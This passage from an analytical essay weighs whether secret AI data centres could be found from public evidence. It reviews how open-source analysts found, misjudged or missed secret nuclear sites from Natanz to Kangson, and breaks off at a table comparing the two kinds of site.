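Frontier AI lacks the open record that made the silence of 1942 meaningful. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, but commercial competition is enough to explain that. Researchers also stop publishing for ordinary reasons, such as joining a company that restricts papers. Suppose that 10,000 people publish regularly on large models and 5% of them stop each year. If another 50 stopped because they had joined a secret project, an analyst would have a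 list of 550 missing authors, of whom only 9% worked on the project. It would be more suspicious if fifty specialists in linking chips left the same few universities within months, but a well-funded start-up would recruit in the same way. In China, restrictions on foreign access to databases since 2022 would make many researchers with no link to secret projects appear to have stopped publishing.

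A lack of evidence in job postings can mislead. In June 2026, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, looked for signs that six Chinese developers were using foreign cloud computing and found none. A month later Kratsios made his claim about Thailand, and a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that the company could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. Wu and colleagues had drawn no conclusion from the lack of evidence, but anyone who had inferred that none of the six used foreign cloud computing would probably have been wrong.

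Companies' unreleased models are a more immediate problem. Outsiders normally learn of a training run when the company releases the resulting model, which for GPT-4 was seven months after training ended. Some models are never released. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. From outside, the computers that trained those models look the same as any others.

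State laws add a little to what analysts can learn. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from 1 January 2027, with incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). SB 53 also covers models used only internally. Developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, but the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests. Neither state requires developers to publish where they train. SB 53's whistleblower protections might lead to more tip-offs, although they cover reports to the authorities and to managers, not to newspapers.

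### The Beijing Military City

China's armed forces are building a complex in south-west Beijing that covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, according to the Financial Times. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that it could conceal a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He cites the site's size, signs of underground construction, security that nobody would question, and a nearby lake that could cool the computers and partly mask their heat.

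Each of these would help someone hide a data centre, but a military command centre would have most of them anyway, so they do little to distinguish the two explanations. Webster's size comparison is also misleading. He compares the complex with 92 acres for Meta's campus in Louisiana, but that is roughly the planned floor area of the buildings, and the site covers about 2,250 acres. His argument that training favours a single large campus is weaker now that developers are spreading training runs over several campuses.

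Webster acknowledges that he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that China would try to conceal any. On that reasoning, a satellite image with no sign of computing is not evidence for or against the theory. Analysts could still test the most ambitious version of it. A gigawatt of computing needs heavy power lines, large substations or its own power plant, and it must release its heat somewhere, even if it is underground. If repeated optical and thermal images showed none of this, a campus on the scale of Colossus 2 would become very unlikely. The same test would not work for a few thousand chips, because they would need only a few megawatts, which a military headquarters of that size could easily use for ordinary purposes.

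## What think tanks have found in nuclear monitoring

Nobody outside the Chinese government can yet check whether the military complex in south-west Beijing contains a data centre. Nuclear weapons analysts have used public evidence to make claims about secret sites for more than twenty years, and inspectors or governments have later confirmed some of those claims. Analysts now use largely the same methods on AI sites.

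### The analysts and the inspectors

The Institute for Science and International Security, a small Washington group founded by the physicist David Albright, concentrates on plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, study missiles as well as nuclear plants. 38 North, a Stimson Center website, covers North Korea. The Federation of American Scientists is best known for counting weapons. Korda, who works there, says his colleague Hans Kristensen has done this for more than 20 years using budget documents, treaty data, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, without ever holding a security clearance.

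Think tanks can sometimes check their findings against those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites in countries that have agreed to inspections and compare what they find with what the government has declared. No agency provides a similar check for AI data centres.

The IAEA's access to a country depends on its government. The agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026), so it follows the country's nuclear programme through satellite images and state media photographs. When the IAEA agrees with a think tank about North Korea, it is therefore giving a second opinion on much the same evidence.

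### Natanz

The search for Iran's enrichment plant started with a tip-off from the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The council's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) recounts how the group named secret nuclear projects at Natanz and Arak at a Washington press conference on 14 August 2002 and said that Natanz had a plant for making reactor fuel. The Arms Control Association reported that the State Department declined to comment that day because the claims involved intelligence matters.

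The Institute for Science and International Security used the group's information to locate both sites and bought satellite images of them. Albright and Hinderstein (2002) published the results in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* on 12 December, 120 days after the press conference. They used the image alone to identify the buildings at Arak as a plant for making heavy water, which some reactors need.

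The analysts disagreed with the exiles about Natanz. They thought the site was unlikely to be a fuel plant and might instead be a uranium enrichment plant, probably one using gas centrifuges. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for a bomb. The analysts relied on unnamed "other sources" as well as the image, so an outsider who bought the same image could not have fully repeated their analysis.

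According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the IAEA did not know about Natanz until the exiles spoke. That autumn, IAEA staff also concluded from commercial images and information from member states that Natanz was an enrichment plant. If the institute's other sources included people who knew of the IAEA's work, the institute's conclusion was not independent of the IAEA's.

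According to the Acronym Institute, the State Department's spokesman said the day after the images appeared that Iran had been caught building a secret underground site. Iran's president acknowledged the plant on 9 February 2003, and the head of the IAEA visited it later that month, after Iran had cancelled a visit planned for December. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, reported that the IAEA considered the centrifuges sophisticated and the product of a large, expensive effort.

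The December paper gives no starting date for Natanz, so it is less clear how long the plant had been under construction before the exiles named it. The delay was long enough for the Arak plant to be nearly finished by February 2003, though Natanz still seemed several years from completion. Iran had not necessarily broken its reporting rules by then, because its agreement with the IAEA did not require it to admit inspectors to a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived.

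Analysts used satellite images to correct the exiles' account of what Natanz was for, but only after the exiles had told them where to look. Iran covers about 1.6 million square kilometres, and no think tank could have bought sharp images of all of it.

### China's silo fields

The analysts who found China's new missile silos in 2021 had no such tip-off, and their search is the best example of a successful one in the nuclear record. They knew what a silo under construction looked like because of a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television. According to Korda, Kristensen used the video to locate a training area of about 1,000 square kilometres near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, that outsiders had not previously identified.

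Builders at Jilantai put a shelter over each silo while they worked on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* explains that the shelters protect wet concrete from sandstorms and temperatures below -25°C, and hide the work from satellites. The first four were solid sheds, but in early 2021 the builders switched to inflatable domes like those over tennis courts. An image from August 2019, taken before one site's shelter went up, showed a hole six metres wide inside a shallower one of 14 to 15 metres. That image gave analysts good reason to think that similar shelters elsewhere covered silos.

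Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute, found the same shelters near Yumen, in Gansu province. He and his colleague Jeffrey Lewis had spent weeks studying commercial images of north-western China, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120 silos under construction, each about 3 kilometres from its nearest neighbour. Press reports put the number at 119.

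The analysts who identified China's missile silo field near Yumen relied on Planet's small satellites, which photographed the area almost daily at 3 metres per pixel. A sharper image covered only about 80 square kilometres. Published estimates of the field's size range from about 800 to 1,800 square kilometres, so photographing it once at higher resolution would have taken 10 to 23 images, and the analysts would have needed to know where to point the satellite. Each dome over a construction site covered about 4,125 square metres, or some 460 pixels at 3 metres per pixel. That was enough to recognise a shape repeated more than a hundred times.

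Coarse images can also mislead. The Federation found sites with similar spacing that turned out, in sharper images, to be wind turbines.

The Washington Post published the discovery on 30 June 2021. Lewis and Eveleth first thought that construction had begun after February 2021, but older images showed that it had started in March 2020. They found the field about 15 months after work began, but only about four months after most of the construction started. The first 11 shelters, built between March and October 2020, were solid sheds like those Kristensen had already found at Jilantai, so analysts knew what to look for and had the images they needed at least eight months before anyone reported the field.

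Other analysts found the next field much faster. Korda and Kristensen announced about 110 silos near Hami, in Xinjiang, on 26 July, four months after work there began and less than four weeks after the Yumen news (Bugos and Masterson 2021, *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*). Domes covered at least 14 of the sites, according to The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*. The analysts estimated the rest from the layout.

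In August a US Air Force research institute reported a field of at least 29 silos near Ordos, in Inner Mongolia. Korda now puts the total for all three fields at 320, which implies about 90 at Ordos, roughly three times the first count. Analysts who find a site early may badly underestimate its final size.

US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, responded to the Hami report by writing that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* describes how Strategic Command's commander encouraged the outside analysts. The command presumably had better images than the analysts did, but it also had an interest in publicising a Chinese build-up.

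Later images provided a separate check. By late 2021, builders had removed more than 40 shelters, and the Federation could see what looked like silo hatches underneath. China's foreign ministry had said only that it was not aware of the situation at Hami.

The images could not show how many silos would hold missiles. Lewis thought China might be building more silos than missiles, to make an attacker waste weapons on empty ones. Eveleth had no firm view. Analysts of AI sites have the same problem with a finished data hall, which may be full of chips or half empty.

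The domes hid the silos but made the fields easier to find, because the builders used the same domes at several sites. Epoch AI's analysts recognised Amazon's Mississippi site in the same way. A developer who wanted to hide a data centre could avoid being recognised by using a different design.

### Counting warheads

Outside analysts have also estimated the size of whole arsenals, and in one case a government later published the actual number. The U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) disclosed that the country had 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009.

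Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the disclosed figure was 87 warheads away from the estimate he and Robert Norris had published in February 2009. They had estimated about 5,200 warheads, a difference of 1.7%. Some of that difference may not have been an error, since the stockpile was shrinking and the two figures were for different months.

Korda tells a more striking version, in which the two men had settled on 5,100 warheads and were about to publish when the government announced a figure that differed by only 13. The February 2009 estimate is the better test because it was public before the declaration.

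Norris and Kristensen (2010), in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010*, show how such a total is put together:

| Part of the stockpile | Estimated warheads |
|---|---|
| 450 land-based missiles | 500 |
| 288 submarine missiles, about four warheads each | 1,152 |
| Bombers | 316 |
| Shorter-range weapons | 500 |
| Reserve | about 2,600 |
| Total | about 5,070 |

Analysts can count missiles and submarines, but about half of the warheads were in reserve, with no launcher to count. Official statements helped analysts account for them. In 2004 the government announced that it would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half" by 2012, and in December 2007 it reported that it had already done so. Half of the 2001 stockpile of 10,526 warheads is 5,263, so an analyst with a good estimate for 2001 could have come close to the 2009 figure by halving it. Analysts could also check only their total against the declaration,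 and in a total an overestimate of one part can cancel an underestimate of another.

Outsiders' estimates of chip numbers have a similar strength, because they start from the revenue that Nvidia must report. Neither method works as well where governments and companies publish little. Bugos and Masterson cite a 2021 estimate of 350 Chinese warheads from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose nuclear figures Kristensen and Korda compile. The Pentagon's 2020 report put the number in the low 200s. The two estimates may have counted different categories of warhead, and China has published no total that would resolve the difference.

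Even the United States has not always released the figure. During a later period when the Pentagon had stopped doing so, the Federation of American Scientists unofficially estimated it at about 4,650.

### Finds of 2025 and 2026

On 9 June 2025 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the agency was watching a new building at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, that resembled an enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. He released no images. The next day Lewis and Lair published the coordinates of a building they had already been monitoring, in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* (2025).

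Lewis and Lair measured the central hall at about 95 by 24 metres. Two earlier halls at Yongbyon are 93 metres long, as are the original ones at Kahuta in Pakistan, whose director had helped North Korea to start enriching uranium. They estimated that the hall could fit 24, 28 or 32 cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges), depending on how tightly North Korea packed the machines. These could make 73, 85 or 98 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, respectively.

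In September 2026 Reuters reported that the IAEA had concluded the building was an enrichment plant with room for up to 28 cascades. The agency had matched state media photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit in June with satellite images taken during construction.

The agreement is impressive for a forecast made more than a year earlier, but it may be partly luck. Lewis and Lair calculated how many cascades would fit side by side in one hall, while the photographs show them on two floors. No inspector has been inside to count the cascades.

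Analysts spotted the next expansion at Yongbyon within about two weeks. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*, reported on 29 September that builders had started an annex to the older enrichment plant in the middle of that month. Grossi confirmed the expansion seven weeks later, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026), and the outside of the annex was complete by then.

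Analysts have verified that a new Iranian tunnel site exists north of Isfahan, but not what it is for. Lair (2026), in *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, credits a Twitter user with first identifying the tunnels, which Iran began digging in January 2026. Daily images show builders abandoning one side of a mountain and starting again elsewhere. Lair thinks the tunnels are for a missile base, and expects to be more certain once Iran builds the garages and other surface buildings typical of one.

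Radar has become more useful too. *Satellite images reveal surge in building activity at Iranian nuclear site* (Gooch, 2026) describes how researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, combined six years of radar images with ordinary ones to follow construction at Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. By comparing two passes over the same ground, analysts can detect small disturbances, such as those left by heavy vehicles on a road. The same technique might reveal construction traffic at a data centre in a cloudy region.

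### What the finds have in common

| Site | What drew analysts to it | Time from start of work to publication | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | An exile group's claim | Unknown | Iran, then IAEA inspectors |
| Yumen | Shelters like those at Jilantai | 15 months | US Strategic Command, in general terms |
| Hami | The same shelters | 4 months | US Strategic Command, in general terms |
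| New plant at Yongbyon | A known complex and a hall of familiar size | Unknown | IAEA, without a visit |
| Annex at Yongbyon | A plant already under watch | 2 weeks | IAEA, without a visit |
| Tunnels near Isfahan | A Twitter user's post | About 10 months | Nobody yet |

Analysts made their fastest find at a plant they were already watching. In the other cases, someone first had to supply a location or a recognisable shape. Repeated images mattered in nearly every case. They let Lewis and Eveleth correct their starting date for Yumen and the IAEA see the new Yongbyon plant while it was still under construction.

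Competition between groups also helped. After one team reported the Yumen field, others looked for more and found two within six weeks. But rival analysts often buy images from the same companies and read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear.

Government confirmation may be harder to get for AI sites than for nuclear ones. The United States has long watched foreign nuclear programmes with its own satellites, and the IAEA has a legal right to ask questions about many of them. For an AI data centre, the closest equivalents are company filings and occasional remarks by officials, such as a US official's comment to Reuters that DeepSeek's chips were probably in Inner Mongolia.

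Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the six finds in the table, because the number of sites that analysts missed is unknown. The plant at Kangson dates from 2003, but the public first learned of it in 2018, when a journalist's information led Lewis's team to it. Any count of missed sites made in the 15 years between would have left it out. The Federation warned in 2021 that there might be other relevant Chinese sites that analysts had not spotted.

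Biologists who cannot count every animal in a forest estimate the total by comparing two separate catches, and analysts could in principle do the same with their lists of sites. Suppose one team lists 20 sites, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's sites, so its 15 should be about half of all sites, which would put the total at about 30. The two lists contain 25 different sites, so about five would be on neither list.

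The calculation works only if the teams search independently, but nuclear analysts look for the same signatures in many of the same places. Their lists would therefore overlap too much, and the estimate of missed sites would be too low. A site built to look unlike any on either list would not affect the calculation.

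## What nuclear monitoring missed and got wrong

Syria built a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, beside the Euphrates in the eastern desert, that looked unlike anything on analysts' lists. It followed a North Korean design that analysts knew well, but the builders concealed almost every feature that would have identified it. The public learned of it only after Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007.

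### The reactor at al-Kibar

The Institute for Science and International Security published the first identification of the site nearly seven weeks after the raid. By then officials had told reporters that the target resembled a North Korean reactor. In *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, Albright and Brannan (2007) describe searching a commercial image of a large part of eastern Syria, taken on 10 August, and finding a square building with sides of 47 metres. It was 780 metres from the river, with what looked like a pump station on the bank. Because its walls were about as long as those of the reactor building at Yongbyon, Albright and Brannan estimated that the Syrian reactor would produce 20 to 25 MW of heat and enough plutonium for about one weapon a year.

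The pump station was an important clue because a reactor needs a lot of cooling water. On the day the Institute published, Google Earth posted an older image that showed the building but no pump station. Albright and Brannan wrote that without the pump station, the site's purpose would have been very difficult to interpret.

American intelligence agencies had run into this difficulty. Ogle Earth (2008), a blog about satellite maps, quotes a later report by the Institute that drew on US government experts. In 2005 the agencies learned that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on something in the province. They searched their images harder and found a large building that one expert called "odd and in the middle of nowhere". They labelled it an "enigma facility" and could not say that it was nuclear until the spring of 2007, when they obtained photographs of the inside, reportedly from Israel.

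Israel had not identified the reactor from overhead imagery either. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) relays the writer David Makovsky's account that Israeli agents copied the photographs in March 2007 from a computer in the Vienna home of Syria's atomic energy chief. Amos Yadlin, who led Israeli military intelligence at the time, rates Israel's knowledge of Syrian nuclear activity in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100".

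In a speech that Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) reproduces, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, argued that his analysts would soon have recognised the reactor from satellite images anyway, because Syria laid large cooling pipes to the river in the spring of 2007. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the blog, distrusts agencies' flattering accounts of themselves, but Hayden's claim is plausible, since Albright and Brannan also relied on the link to the river. However, by that summer the CIA judged that the reactor could be close to operating, so images would have identified it very late.

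*Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), a post that reprints a Washington Post story about the Institute's later report, describes how the reactor was disguised. A false roof covered the top, and the building looked small and shallow because the reactor sat in chambers tens of metres deep. The builders apparently buried the power lines in trenches, sent the cooling water underground to the Euphrates instead of using towers, and vented the building through openings in the walls instead of a tall stack.

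Some experts took the absence of these features as evidence against a reactor. In *Syria's Short Stack*, Acton (2008) admits he had told people that the building could not be a nearly finished reactor because it had no stack. Officials later explained that the builders could have pushed a pipe through the false roof once the reactor was running. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei was also sceptical in 2007.

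Inspectors took 19 years to obtain proof. IAEA staff collected uranium particles at the site in 2008, but Syria claimed that they came from Israeli bombs and refused the inspectors further access. Without that access, the agency could conclude in 2011 only that the site was "very likely a nuclear reactor," according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In 2024 inspectors took samples at three related locations, and Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that some contained processed uranium. The Assad government fell in late 2024, and its successors gave the inspectors unrestricted access.

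In September 2026 the IAEA finally confirmed that the building was a reactor under construction. Its inspectors also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected site, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). They learned of that site from a letter Syria sent in July and had to knock down walls to reach the metal (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). Israel had been watching the site, which it called Site 99, for about two years. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that "very few people" in the three governments knew about the material.

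### The enrichment hall at Yongbyon

North Korea hid its enrichment plant at a complex that analysts were already watching. On 12 November 2010, officials at Yongbyon took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues to an observation deck. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), Hecker writes that he had expected a few small groups of centrifuges at most. He saw more than a thousand in a clean, modern hall, and his hosts told him there were 2,000. He thought the control room looked as modern as an American one.

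Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a disused workshop for fuel rods. The North Koreans told him they had started rebuilding it in April 2009, the month they expelled the IAEA's inspectors. They gutted the inside. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) explains that work at the site went on under existing roofs, so satellite images did not reveal the layout. The most obvious change from above was a new blue roof about 120 metres long.

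Over the same period, analysts quickly spotted a new reactor elsewhere in the complex. Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin (2012), in *North Korea from 30,000 feet*, date its first visible construction to late September 2010, and the first public image that suggested a reactor appeared on 4 November. Analysts noticed the reactor after about six weeks, when it was a hole with a concrete slab in it, but for 19 months they missed an enrichment plant in a renovated building.

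Monitoring electricity use would not have helped analysts find the plant. Hecker's hosts told him its capacity was 8,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year. Modern commercial centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, so the plant would draw about 46 kilowatts on average. A single rack of modern AI chips draws more than twice as much. Even if North Korea's centrifuges used ten times as much electricity per unit, the plant would need less than half a megawatt.

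Outsiders also underestimated the size of the plant they had missed. In early October 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security judged North Korea capable of building a pilot plant with 500 to 1,000 centrifuges. After Hecker's visit it described 2,000 as "greater but consistent" with its earlier estimates, according to Kyodo News (2010). That description understated the difference, since 2,000 is at least twice the earlier figure.

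The visit came about partly by chance. About a week earlier, officials at Yongbyon had mentioned the plant to Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy. Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* reports that the foreign ministry in Pyongyang was surprised the officials had told him. Pritchard replied that nobody would believe the plant was peaceful unless inspectors, or at least Hecker, could see it.

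### Three thousand warheads in tunnels

Analysts have also reported things that did not exist. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, spent three years with his students studying the tunnels where China protects its missiles. WHQR's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011) lists their materials as Google Earth, a few thousand military documents and a couple of television shows. The tunnels exist, but Karber suggested in 2011 that they might hold as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, roughly ten times the usual estimates.

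The 363-page study had prompted a congressional hearing and reached the vice chief of staff of the US Air Force before it was published, according to DefenceTalk. The Washington Post made the story public. Georgetown University's *GU Students Help Discover China's Hidden Nuclear Tunnels* quotes John Bolton, a former under secretary for arms control, praising the students on Fox News and urging intelligence agencies to look at their work.

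The strongest objection to Karber's figure of 3,000 Chinese warheads did not depend on images. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen (2011) calculated how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium such an arsenal would need. At 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium each, 3,000 warheads need 9 to 12 tons. China had made about 2 tons and had roughly 1.8 left after its tests, enough for 450 to 600 warheads if it kept nothing in reserve. It also had about 16 tons of highly enriched uranium but would have needed at least 45. Kristensen estimated that China had 240 warheads. Nine years later the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s, so China's later expansion, including its silo fields, does not show that Karber's figure was right for 2011.

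Kristensen also checked an image that the study used to identify a valley near Kunming as a base where mobile missile launchers could hide in the mountainside. He laid a picture of the launcher over the image at the same scale and found that the roads and tunnel mouths were too narrow for it to turn. He thought the buildings looked more like a munitions depot.

Lewis and Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced one of Karber's supporting figures, 2,350 warheads, to its source. Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) follows it backwards:

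- Karber's slides cited Chinese blog posts, which discussed an essay under the name of a student in Singapore.
- Someone had copied the essay from a 1995 thread on Usenet, an early internet forum.
- The thread relied on a mathematics professor's summary of an article in *The Trend*, a Hong Kong magazine.
- *The Trend* appears to have adapted its numbers from a 1986 article by an American, Bradley Hahn, in *Navy International*.

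Karber believed that the number came from a leaked Chinese military document. Kulacki went to Hong Kong, searched the magazine's back issues and found that the article cited no such document. The article claimed that China had six ballistic missile submarines of a type it had barely begun to build. *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* (Kulacki, 2011) notes that a revised version of Karber's slides still labelled the number as Chinese data from 1995.

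Karber answered his critics by saying that nobody in the arms-control community knew how many weapons China had. Nobody knew the exact number, but estimates of plutonium production still ruled out 3,000. Hui Zhang explains the tunnels more simply in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, arguing that a country with a few hundred weapons needs to protect them from a first strike.

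### Lavizan-3

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that had correctly named Natanz, held another press conference in Washington on 24 February 2015. It claimed that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 with two advanced types of centrifuge at Lavizan-3, a site under the north-eastern suburbs of Tehran. The Washington Times (2015) reported the claim and noted that nobody could immediately verify it. The Tower relayed a Washington Post report that the site's tunnels supposedly began beneath a building for processing passports and identity cards. Within days, volunteers had relabelled the place on Wikimapia, an online map that anyone can edit.

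Lewis and a colleague found someone who had recently visited the building. In Arms Control Wonk's *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015), Lewis reports that it was a plant for identity documents, as Iran had said. The exiles had also shown a photograph of a thick door, supposedly lined with lead to stop radiation. Analysts traced the picture to the website of an Iranian company that makes safes. The group's supporters dismissed this as the work of websites friendly to Tehran, but the lead lining made no sense in any case, because a couple of sheets of paper stop the main kind of radiation uranium gives off.

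Phillip Baxter, then a doctoral student, checked satellite images for the same post. He found no substation, no truck entrance, and no patches of snow melted by warm air escaping above the alleged halls. More than a dozen images taken over ten years showed no vehicles on the grounds. The ground above the alleged halls had not changed since 2004.

Some of these observations are stronger evidence than others. Syria had hidden the power lines and ventilation at al-Kibar, so not seeing them there proved little. The missing substation is especially weak evidence, since a hall like the one at Yongbyon could run on the power supply of an ordinary commercial building. The undisturbed ground is better evidence, although Iran could have dug from the side. The visitor's account was the most decisive evidence.

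The group's record since Natanz has been poor enough to justify caution. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that an earlier announcement of a "secret nuclear facility" identified no specific nuclear purpose, and thought the group might be getting information from people connected to foreign intelligence agencies. In 2025 the group's spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, presented another site and acknowledged that the images showed no immediate evidence of the alleged work. PJ Media (2025), a partisan American website, quotes him as saying that he used satellite pictures only to help people understand where the sites were. Outsiders can therefore check only the location.

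### Kangson

Hecker left Yongbyon worried that North Korea had another enrichment plant of equal or greater size, and warned that it would be hard to detect. Milonopoulos and colleagues showed that there had to be at least a small one. North Korea announced on 4 September 2009 that its enrichment experiments had succeeded, but an image from June 2009 shows the future enrichment hall at Yongbyon unchanged since the inspectors left in April. The North Koreans could not have rebuilt the hall and completed their experiments in three months, so they must have done the experiments somewhere else. The image and the announcement did not reveal where.

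In 2018 Lewis's team and the journalist Ankit Panda identified a large building at Kangson as an enrichment plant, but other experts were unconvinced. In December 2020 Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, argued that the building lacked features he would expect at such a plant and was more likely to make parts for centrifuges. The IAEA was cautious, writing that year that Kangson shared some characteristics with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and that its age would fit the history of the programme if it was also one.

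Both readings were reasonable, because the two sides had much the same images of the outside of the building, and a factory that makes centrifuges and a hall that runs them can look alike from above.

In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges, without naming the place. Analysts compared the interior with the dimensions of known buildings. That November the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the photographs were consistent with the structure of the Kangson complex. By June 2025 he was describing Kangson as an undeclared enrichment facility without the earlier qualification.

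The reassessment strongly favours Lewis's team, although no inspector has been inside Kangson. In 2021, the evidence did not justify counting the site as either a success or a false alarm for open-source analysis.

### Who controls the images

The analysts who found China's silo fields and those who measure data centres buy their images from a handful of companies, which governments regulate. The United States has let private companies operate imaging satellites since 1992, but their federal licences allow the government to restrict what they photograph or sell on national security grounds. A separate 1996 law forbids American companies to sell images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign sellers. Regulators kept that limit at 2 metres per pixel until 2020, when they changed it to 40 centimetres. At that resolution, an analyst could probably count cooling towers at an Israeli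 data centre but not the small fans on its chillers.

The government can also restrict access to images as a customer. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of Afghanistan during the American bombing campaign. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to a programme that shares commercial images with allies, and Maxar, the supplier now called Vantor, confirmed the cut-off. Washington restored access within about a week. The suspension shows how quickly users abroad can lose a source, but it covered images that the American government had paid for, so it does not show that a think tank with its own contract would lose access.

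Satellite companies also limit access to their images. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, Planet published pictures of bombed Iranian bases the next day. It later announced a 14-day delay for images of some parts of the Middle East, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. The article also notes that the New York Times had used satellite images to confirm that an American strike had hit an Iranian primary school by mistake, a finding that a government at war might want to delay.

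A two-week delay in releasing images would hardly matter to someone following a data centre that takes two years to build. A long refusal to sell them would matter much more, particularly from Planet, whose near-daily images revealed the field at Yumen. Analysts could turn to European or Asian sellers, at least for a country those sellers' governments were willing to expose.

Chinese companies now sell sharp images as well. In June 2026 Changguang Satellite posted detailed pictures of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters in California, soon after the United States sanctioned it for allegedly helping Iran. Zhang Tong (2026), in *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*, quotes a spokesman who called the release "routine satellite news". The pictures show offices, but the same satellites could photograph data centres such as Colossus 2. American control over images therefore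 protects American sites less and less. The sanctions could still limit American analysts, who generally cannot do business with a sanctioned company.

### Money, politics and the cost of errors

Most nuclear analysts depend on grants. The Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund paid for Kristensen's rebuttal of Karber. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the field's largest funders, announced in 2021 that it was withdrawing. Training is also scarce. Korda writes that most experts outside government, including him, are self-taught. More than 250 people applied for a short course his organisation offered in Montreal in June 2026. He fears that without mentoring and quality control the field will produce more "reckless or incorrect analyses".

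Checking a bad claim also takes more work than making one. Karber's students could find the blog posts from a desk in Washington, while Kulacki had to fly to Hong Kong and go through old magazines. Kulacki had explained much of the problem to the Post's reporter before the article appeared, and the paper did not print the letters he and Lewis wrote afterwards. Kristensen expected people to forget the details and remember the headlines.

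Governments and campaigners use open-source work for their own purposes. The Institute's detailed report on al-Kibar relied on briefings by officials of the Bush administration, which had spent months deciding how to present the raid. Much of what the officials said turned out to be right, but readers could easily have mistaken the report for independent confirmation of the government's account. The exiles announced Lavizan-3 while Iran was negotiating limits on its nuclear programme with six powers, and demanded that the talks continue only if the IAEA inspected the site at once.

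An ambiguous observation can be dangerous when the observer is able to attack the site. In the summer of 2026, Israelis monitoring Site 99 saw movements there and suspected that Syria was trying to reach the nuclear material. Israeli officials told Axios that Israel threatened to bomb the site again, though an American official said it was never on the verge of doing so. The United States asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA, which could inspect the site.

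Mistakes about AI sites have so far done less harm than mistakes in nuclear monitoring. Epoch AI, for example, could correct its estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site without anyone suffering. Naming the user of a site is riskier, because a company wrongly linked to the Chinese military could lose its chip supply or its bank.

### How AI sites differ

The nuclear cases are a useful guide only where the two kinds of site resemble each other.

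| | Secret nuclear site | Large AI site |
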